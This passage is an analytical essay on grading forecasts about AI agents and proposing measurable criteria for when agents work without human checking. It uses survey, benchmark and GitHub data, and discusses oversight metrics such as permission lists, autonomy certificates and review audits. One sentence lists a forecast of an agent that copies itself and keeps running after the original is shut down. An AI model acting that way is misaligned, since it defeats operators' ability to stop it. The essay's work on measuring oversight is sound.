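In the tracker's summary, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. The same 27 make up 61% of the total if the nine predictions that nobody can test yet are left out, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out as well. By the tracker's grading, predictions about capabilities were mostly running late, while those about security and other risks were often early.

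*AI 2027*'s predictions about agents in use are mostly descriptions, so AI Futures Project graded them in words. The scenario predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that these would "struggle to get widespread usage". The group judged this correct and pointed to ChatGPT Agent, whose launch material shows it booking a trip. The product's disappointing reception therefore counts in favor of this prediction and against Altman's.

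The scenario also predicted that coding agents would behave more like employees, taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and making substantial changes on their own. The group called this "fairly accurate", citing the revenue of Claude Code, whose use had grown more than tenfold in three months. It did not find especially heavy use through Slack or Microsoft Teams, but thought the prediction was right in spirit because people were using agents with increasing autonomy, though it gave no measurement of this. Anthropic's study from the same month only partly supports the claim of increasing autonomy, because only the longest turns in Claude Code had clearly lengthened.

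### What the State of AI Report predicted about agents

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its team grades a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made since 2018, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The team promises never to edit a prediction after publication and gives a one-line reason for each grade. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grades, including these for forecasts about agents and automated research.

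| Forecast | Period | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agents far surpass the best results in a complex environment, such as a major video game | 2023–24 | Miss | Not yet, despite promising work |
| A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an AI scientist | 2024–25 | Hit | A workshop accepted one |
| A major retailer reports more than 5% of online sales from agents' purchases, and advertising spending on AI agents reaches $5 billion | 2025–26 | Miss | No evidence that either figure was reached |
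| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to paper | 2025–26 | Partial | Several reported discoveries, but no broad agreement on their significance |
| A cyberattack using deepfakes or agents triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | 2025–26 | Partial | The UN Security Council took up AI risks, but no attack was shown to have triggered an emergency debate |

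The retail forecast is the only one of the five about ordinary commercial use, and it has the clearest threshold. But grading it depends on a retailer publishing the figure. The closest evidence in the grading is a claim of about $1 billion in annual transactions by the founder of a company called Instinct, and that amount can't be converted into any retailer's share of sales.

The prediction about cyberattacks shows how generous a partial grade can be. An attack was supposed to cause the debate, but none happened, and it's hard to see what part of the forecast came true except that diplomats discussed AI. The team advises readers to treat partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". Of the ten forecasts it graded in 2026, two were hits and five were partial, so that year's score is 20% if partial grades count as zero and 45% if they count as half.

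Forecasts about deployment can have clear answers. In 2019 the team predicted that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage and that no company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The highest figure it found was Waymo's 1.45 million. Companies counted the miles driven, though mileage doesn't measure how often a person intervened.

The State of AI team found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened too late to count. Adoption did not seem clearly harder to predict than research. Among forecasts made up to 2024, those about industry, including adoption and products, scored 75% counting half points, against 63% for research. There were only ten industry forecasts, so the difference could easily be chance.

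### Benchmark forecasts and real-world forecasts

Forecasts about benchmarks are much easier to grade because somebody publishes a score. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. A project called AI Digest recruited them through a newsletter and social media posts. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

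| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
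| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench and, to a lesser degree, OSWorld. They were much less accurate on the two measures of AI's real-world impact, forecasting about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

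Benchmark forecasts aren't always simple to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the scenario's benchmark predictions for August 2025 had come true only weeks late. A commenter pointed out that the scenario referred to OSWorld, while the post used scores from its corrected successor, OSWorld-Verified. Some models score differently on the two versions. One of Anthropic's scored eight points higher on the new version, and OpenAI's Operator scored seven points lower. The post and the commenter also disagreed about whether an 82% score on SWE-bench Verified counted, because the model had made several attempts in parallel. Even if it did count, the commenter thought progress was at least a third slower than predicted. The disagreement was real but narrow, because both sides could state the scores and the rule they disputed.

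Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

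Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), seems to contradict this, since it found that predictions about 2025 had mostly expected too much. Much of the difference comes from who was in the sample. Taylor collected notable public predictions and acknowledged that people who make them tend to expect impressive results soon. One said that Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Todd relied largely on panels and surveys, which also include people who expect little and would never post about it. So forecasts about AI can be too cautious on average even if the best-known ones are too bold.

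Todd suggests that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Extending that rule to Altman's one-year forecast would put agents in the workforce between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. The rule is based on too few cases about actual use to rely on heavily. Todd's best measure of use is the share of work tasks that people did with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

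A good record of forecasting benchmark scores, such as those on FrontierMath, is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast deployment, including when agents will work unsupervised. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on future scores and still disagree by decades about AI's effects, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

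Revenue is better evidence, since customers pay for what they use, and it has grown faster than nearly everyone expected. *AI 2027*, one of the boldest scenarios, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But revenue and other measures of use, such as the share of tasks that are AI-assisted, can grow whether or not people check the agents' work. The word "assisted" also suggests that a person was still involved in most of those tasks.

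### Why the grades are hard to trust

Several of the best-known graders grade their own forecasts. AI Futures Project, the State of AI team and Todd all do this, and in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* Kokotajlo evaluates his own 2021 essay. Forecasters know what they meant, and these ones admit some large errors, but in borderline cases a forecaster can appeal to the "spirit" of a prediction or award a partial hit. Outsiders aren't necessarily stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an admirer of the scenario, rated it more favorably than its own authors did four months later.

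Both forecasters and graders sometimes treat programming as if it were the whole economy. Newport describes how success with coding agents made it seem natural that agents would soon manage other jobs too. AI Futures Project made a similar leap as a grader when it cited a programming tool's revenue as support for a prediction that "AIs function more like employees". Newport's verdict, in contrast, gives programming too little weight. Programmers are part of the workforce, so agents that do much of their work count for something, even if ChatGPT Agent couldn't handle the drop-down menu.

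Many forecasts also don't specify a denominator. ChatGPT Agent's peak of four million users was 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users, but 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A target of 10% was therefore either just met or missed by a factor of 17, depending on which users OpenAI meant to count. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code or how to measure it. Taylor judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. That seems reasonable, since ten routine lines may matter less than one difficult one, but Taylor had to decide after the deadline what the forecast meant.

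A more basic problem with Karpathy's "decade of agents" is that it can't be graded before about 2035. Taylor's collection lists his estimate under that year as a forecast about AGI. Until then, almost any event can fit it. A failed product can be read as evidence that agents need more time, and a successful one as the progress expected during the decade. Even his own change of mind about coding agents after two months didn't clearly count against the estimate. The State of AI team, explaining its one-year deadlines, wrote that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is too harsh on Karpathy, who can still be wrong in 2035, but nobody can use his estimate to check before then whether he is on course.

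A forecast with a near deadline can be graded provisionally before it comes due. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) considered the claim that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It left the claim open because 18 months remained and, although coding agents were strong, nobody had yet shown an AI doing research alone from start to finish.

Forecasting sites are supposed to avoid these problems by publishing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that they keep "gaming resolution criteria". Alexander also reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. That should make forecasts cheaper, but it won't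 fix badly written questions.

Even carefully written questions can fail because they depend on someone else's records. AI Digest had to void a survey question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion when the company dropped the category. On another question, the median forecaster gave a 65% chance that OpenAI's rating for "model autonomy" would rise from low to medium, and it did. But the rating describes how dangerous a model's abilities could be, and OpenAI could raise it while a person still approved everything the model did, so this was not a successful forecast of autonomous agents.

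None of these gradings measured how often people had stopped checking agents' work, and the State of AI team's nine predictions for 2027 don't cover it. Those predictions include a card company's rule on who is liable for an agent's purchases, an agent that learns from a month of customers' work, and an agent that copies itself and keeps running after the original is shut down.

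## Criteria that would show whether the forecast has come true

People who grade forecasts about AI agents have mostly had to decide afterwards what the forecasts meant. A forecaster can avoid this by writing a resolvable question, one that people who disagree about AI would answer the same way once they had the facts. A question about agents working without human verification has to specify nine things.

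| What to settle | A choice that would work | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of agent | A language-model system that chooses its own steps | Spam filters and office scripts count |
| Unit | Actions, finished tasks or organisations | One office can score 10%, 99% or 100% |
| Missing check | No person examines the work before it takes effect | Work that someone reads at the end counts as unchecked |
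| Seriousness | Actions the organisation can't undo on its own | Typo fixes swamp payments |
| Sector | Named sectors, with software separate | Programming stands in for the whole economy |
| Threshold | A share of all units, such as half | One pilot is enough |
| Duration | Twelve months without a break | A launch counts even if the firm soon retreats |
| Data source | A record that someone already keeps | Nobody can find the answer |
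| Judge | A named outsider with no stake | Forecasters grade themselves |

The choice of unit alone can change whether the forecast counts as true. Suppose an office's agent takes 2,000 actions and finishes 50 tasks in a week, and a person approves 20 of the actions and reads 45 of the finished tasks. Then 99% of the actions ran without approval, but only 10% of the tasks took effect unread. A count of organisations that let any agent work go out unread would include this office.

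The seriousness of a change matters because firms check selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about reviewing code, quotes the advice that "only material changes require human sign-off". A team that follows this advice might let 95 changes in 100 through unread and have someone read the five that touch payments or passwords. Counting all changes equally would make the team look almost fully hands-off, even though it reads every serious one.

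Missing data can make an otherwise well-written question impossible to resolve. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and later resolve 1,499 questions, mostly on current affairs, and an expert rechecked 100 of the answers. Three of the 100 had no valid answer because the data didn't exist. A US government shutdown had stopped one source, and in the other two cases the named source didn't publish the figure. The AI judge identified only one of the three. Questions about agents are probably at greater risk, because most of the figures belong to companies that have never promised to release them.

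### A published question and its loopholes

*Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* is a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. It resolves as yes only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed the training of a model by itself. The criteria are long and careful but still leave a lot open to interpretation. An automated system wrote the question from a research paper, and the market put the chance of a yes at 31%.

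The title sets the minimum cost at $1 million, but the detailed criteria set it at $10 million, so a $3 million run would count under the title but not under the criteria. The answer would also be no if a company trained models this way every week but never announced it. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it will happen, and a 50% chance that the company would then announce it, should forecast 30%, which is close to the market price. A reader could easily take that price as strong doubt that it will happen.

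The criteria allow a person to give the "Go" at the start and people to examine the finished model before anyone uses it, so the question could resolve as yes with human verification at both ends. The agent needs the authority to change settings without review but doesn't have to use it, so an agent that picked one setting and then watched the run would pass. An agent would fail if it ever paused and needed a person's approval to resume, even after making thousands of decisions alone.

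One run at one company is enough for the forecast to come true, though a run at Meta or a Chinese laboratory doesn't count. A better forecast would cover every run in a given year that costs more than a set amount, and state what share of them must finish without a person approving any change. It would also name an outside evaluator with access to the company's records as the judge.

Some questions have much looser criteria. Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) resolves when journalists report that OpenAI believes it has agents that can reliably carry out tasks over several days. Nobody needs to establish that the agents are reliable or that anyone uses them. Its only forecaster gave a median of May 2025.

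### Whether leading agents act without action approval

The four questions in this and the next three subsections are illustrations, resolved on the evidence of early December 2026.

> **Illustration 1.** On December 1, 2026, will both Claude Code and Codex, with the default settings for a new individual subscriber, edit files and run commands within a project without a person approving each step? An independent tester will install both and check.

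The answer is **yes**, assuming OpenAI hasn't tightened Codex's permissions since May. According to *Choose a permission mode* in the Claude Code Docs, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation from May, Codex runs commands freely inside its sandbox.

The answer depends on the question's wording and date. If the question also covered steps outside the sandbox, the answer would be no, because Codex asks the user by default before taking them. The answer was also no in March 2026, when Anthropic still described Claude Code as asking for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. It has since changed to yes, although users were already approving 93% of those prompts.

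The missing figure is the share of sessions that actually run on the default, which Anthropic and OpenAI could both count.

### Whether finished work takes effect unread

> **Illustration 2.** In the second half of 2026, did more than half of the agent-written code changes merged into public GitHub projects take effect before anyone had read them? A research group with access to GitHub's records decides the answer.

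It is **unknown** whether AI agents already work without human verification in software, even though software is the field with the best records. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged changes written by agents. The researchers found no exchange of feedback and no reviewer edits in 288 (79%), saw human involvement in 56, and couldn't tell in 20. The answer for this sample is a clear yes if nobody read those 288 changes, and a clear no if a maintainer read each one without commenting before merging it.

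The overall rate of visible human involvement also depends on the mix of agents in the sample. People were visibly involved in 29 of 49 merged changes by GitHub's Copilot but in only 1 of 167 by Codex. A sample with more Copilot changes would have shown a much higher rate, even if people supervised each agent exactly as before.

Many agent-written changes are missing from such samples because nobody labels them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers code that sets up servers and networks, identified 27,842 proposed changes in which an agent's role was undisclosed and 10,779 in which it was disclosed. The undisclosed ones were also merged more often (87% against 76%), so they made up about three-quarters of the merged agent-written changes. The people who submitted them may have read every line first, but GitHub would have no record of it.

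The share of work reviewed only by AI depends on whether we count all finished work or only work that takes effect. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the changes that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. If a project received equal numbers of each, AI-only review would cover half of the finished changes but 40% of the merged ones.

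A low rate of human review is also weak evidence that the forecast has come true, because people's own code often goes unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, in projects that received both kinds of change, about 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones had a recorded review by a person. Even without a review, though, the person who wrote a change has at least seen the code. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes.

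Checking the forecast requires knowing the share of merged code changes that nobody had opened. GitHub could probably estimate this from its logs, but it would miss people who read the code in an editor on their own computer. Letters, invoices and reports have no central platform like GitHub that could make such an estimate.

### Whether agents take irreversible actions alone

> **Illustration 3.** Did at least a quarter of agents' actions in 2026 take effect before a person had examined them, counting only actions that the agents' organisation could not undo on its own, such as sending a payment or accepting a contract? An auditor decides from a random sample of organisations.

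It is **unknown** whether this criterion has been met, because nobody has measured how often agents' output takes effect without a person reading it. It certainly happens sometimes. For example, Air Canada had to pay a refund because its chatbot's reply was in effect legally binding, though no employee had read it.

Anthropic could supply part of the answer from data it already has. Its study of tool calls included about 8,000 that appeared irreversible, and its record of human involvement could be used to estimate the share of those that involved a human, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. That estimate would still miss approvals made in customers' own software, so calculating the full figure would require customers' records.

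For payments, the criteria should probably cover the share of money that goes unverified as well as the share of actions. If an agent pays 1,000 invoices of $200 without verification and refers a single $5 million invoice to a manager, 99.9% of the invoices go unverified, but only about 4% of the money does.

### Whether the practice has lasted outside software

> **Illustration 4.** This question covers December 2025 to November 2026 and five sectors: banking, insurance, health care, retail and construction. In at least three of these sectors, did at least a quarter of large firms let agents make one kind of decision about money, stock or people's entitlements without a person checking it first? A national statistics office decides the answer from a random sample of firms.

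This criterion has not been met, mainly because of the twelve-month condition. Any firm that counts must have started by December 2025. In Gartner's survey that year, only 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, so it is unlikely that a quarter of firms in three sectors had them in continuous use by then. The survey reported by PYMNTS also found that retailers and construction firms mostly limited agents to looking things up, so all three of the other sectors would have to pass.

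The question is worded to exclude answers to customers' enquiries, which Klarna's assistant and similar products elsewhere had been giving for well over a year. If it included them, the answer would be unknown.

The surveys don't record the date each firm stopped checking, which is needed to tell whether a firm has gone a full year without checking. A firm that stops today won't reach a full year until December 2027.

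### Interim tests for the decade of agents

Karpathy's estimate of about ten years, made in October 2025, needs earlier checkpoints if anyone is to learn from it before 2035. They can come from turning the estimate into a rate. Suppose "fit to hire" means that an agent finishes tasks of four to eight hours 99% of the time. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 35% of such research tasks unaided. If they fail at a constant rate per hour of task length, that rate has to fall by a factor of

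ln 0.35 / ln 0.99 ≈ 104,

which is 6.7 halvings. Spread over the nine years to autumn 2035, that is one halving every 16 months. If each halving takes *d* months, the success rate after *m* months is 0.35 raised to the power 2^(−*m*/*d*).

| Date | One halving every 7.5 months (99% in late 2030) | Every 16 months (99% in 2035) | Every 34 months (99% in 2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 75% | 56% | 45% |
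| December 2029 | 97% | 82% | 62% |
| December 2031 | Over 99% | 93% | 74% |
| December 2033 | Over 99% | 97% | 83% |

The middle column shows the path if Karpathy's forecast of a decade is right. A result near the left-hand column would mean progress was faster than he forecast, and a result near the right-hand column would mean it was slower. At the end of 2027, the two slower paths are only 11 points apart, a gap that a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide. By the end of 2029, they should be easy to tell apart.

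OpenAI's agents are already ahead of the middle path. They finished 13% of these tasks in March 2026, and at one halving every 16 months they would have reached 22% by October. But this is research work at an AI company, much of it programming, and Karpathy has already changed his mind about programming. A fair test would repeat the measurement every year on a fixed set of tasks from workplaces such as an accounts department and a hospital office.

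The success rates measure only competence, so a second data series is needed to track whether people still check the agents' work. The dates here are judgements that people can dispute, and it is much better to do so now than in 2035.

| Test | A decade was too slow if agents pass by the end of | A decade was too fast if they still fail at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| In one sector outside software, over half of agents' finished work takes effect unread | 2028 | 2032 |
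| A quarter of agents' irreversible actions take effect unexamined | 2029 | 2033 |
| Illustration 4, moved to the latest twelve months, resolves as yes | 2030 | 2034 |
| Employers who give an agent and a new intern the same month's work prefer to keep the agent at least half the time | 2031 | 2035 |

The intern test is closest to what Karpathy said, and the other tests cover the further claim that people will stop checking agents' work. If agents beat the interns in 2030 while firms in most sectors still read everything the agents produce, Karpathy would have been too pessimistic about the technology, but a forecast of unchecked work by that year would still have failed.

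### Indirect signs

Some evidence is easier to get than the missing figures, and nearly all of it can mislead.

The number of people employed to review agents' work does not reliably show whether checking is ending. It may fall because better tools have made each review faster, and it may rise even as the share of work reviewed falls. Suppose 10 reviewers read all 1,000 items that a firm's agents produce each week. Two years later, 15 reviewers read 1,500 of the 10,000 items produced each week. The firm employs 50% more reviewers, but the share of work they read has dropped from 100% to 15%.

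Insurance and warranty terms are useful evidence because a company that promises to pay for an agent's errors in work no human approved loses money if it underestimates them. But an insurer can cover a very unreliable agent by charging enough or by capping each claim at a small sum. A refusal to insure may mean only that the insurer has no loss records yet. If a policy requires human approval, the insured firm has a reason to have someone click "approve", whether or not that person reviews the work. The most informative change would be an insurer dropping that requirement without raising the price.

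Incident reports would be far more useful if they recorded whether a person had approved the action, though readers would also need to know how many actions ran with and without approval. For example, if 80 of 100 incidents came from unapproved actions, but 95% of all actions ran without approval, each approved action was almost five times as likely to lead to an incident. This is probably because firms send people the riskiest actions, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether approval helps. Mistakes in unchecked work are also more likely to go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

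Sellers that charge by result, as Intercom does for each resolved conversation, take on part of the cost of failure. This suggests some confidence in the agent but doesn't show who checks the work. For example, a company could advertise an AI agent that completes tax returns at a fixed price, and buyers wouldn't see that accountants correct every return before it goes out.

### Proposals for measuring it

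*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research and whether people can still oversee it. The AI permission list is the metric closest to the forecast. For each kind of action, such as changing live code, starting a training run or deploying a model, the company records how much human approval an agent needs, if any. The Manifold question came from this idea.

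A permission list would show what a company allows, which most outsiders don't know today. Chan and colleagues point out that practice may differ, since managers can grant exceptions freely and approval can be perfunctory. Their list is therefore most useful alongside two of their other metrics. One is the time researchers spend reviewing AI output, measured with time-tracking software. The other is based on random samples of agents' work, with a record of whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was, and what defects were found and when. If the list requires review, but reviewers spend two minutes on each item and most defects surface after release, the review is nominal.

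*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues set no clear point at which their metrics would indicate excessive automation. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish similar measures, including figures on human intervention, but neither has said what value would make it impose limits. None of their published measures covers whether staff understand the work they oversee. This matters for the forecast because a person can examine an experiment's results, and have full power to stop the experiment, without knowing whether the results are right.

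Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates based on their five levels of user involvement. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, nonprofit or company, with evidence that the agent acts at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or setting, since either could change how it behaves.

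A public register of certificates would show how many products can run with the user only observing, and it would replace much of the guesswork about marketing claims. But a certificate shows only the highest level of autonomy an agent can operate at, so the register would not show whether a firm that bought a level 5 agent still read everything it produced. Frequent changes to models and tools would also require frequent renewals, although Feng and colleagues expect renewals for minor changes to go faster.

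READY, the procedure from Chatrath and colleagues for finding out how much review an agent needs, has the advantage of putting the agent and its checkers into one sum. If the firm accepts a share *c* of the agent's answers unread, a share *a* of those are right, and a share *h* of the reviewed cases end up right, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Suppose an agent gets 72.8% of answers right on its own. A firm accepts the 60% of answers the agent is most confident in, and 80% of those are right. It sends the other 40%, of which 62% are right, to human reviewers. If 90% of the reviewed answers end up right, 84% of all answers are right. If the reviewers instead correct 39% of the errors, the rate at which people fixed hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, only 79% of all answers are right.

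Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed the 90% in their hospital study and did not measure it. Their method can also calculate the lowest value of *h* at which an arrangement still meets its target. Firms would do well to publish this minimum, because an auditor could then plant errors, measure how well the reviewers catch them, and compare the result with it. However, READY gives a result for one agent in one workflow, so thousands of firms would have to use something like it before anyone could add up the results for a sector.

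### Who has the data, and why they might release it

Developers hold the data on defaults, sessions and approvals, and they could answer Illustration 1 and part of Illustration 3 within weeks. The firms that use agents know, or could find out, whether anyone reads the work before it goes out, and insurers see the losses. No one has all three kinds of information, so a single company's report, however detailed, can't show whether the forecast has come true.

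Companies tend to publish information that makes them look good. Chan and colleagues expect firms to share strong test results willingly, but they rate permission lists as moderately to highly sensitive because a detailed list could expose security weaknesses. They also worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies that sell agents are tempted to overstate it, since customers like to hear that the product needs no supervision.

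Asking companies for less detail would solve part of the problem. A statement that agents can't change live code without approval reveals far less than a list of every system they can reach. For the most sensitive figures, such as how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups could check the companies' numbers or collect them using a common method. Chan and colleagues also mention a standard proposed by the coding company Cursor for labelling AI-generated code, which would reduce the number of undisclosed changes if programmers adopted it.

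Firms outside the AI industry have less reason to cooperate, because they gain nothing from telling the public how rarely they check their agents' work. Insurers and large customers could give them a financial reason by making approval records a condition of cover or of a contract. Regulators could require the records after a serious incident, but that would produce data only on firms where something had already gone wrong.

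The cheapest improvement may be to add one question to an existing survey. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. It could also ask whether, in the past two weeks, an AI system had sent, paid, signed or deleted anything before an employee looked at it. Some managers wouldn't know, and the bureau could usefully publish the share who said so.
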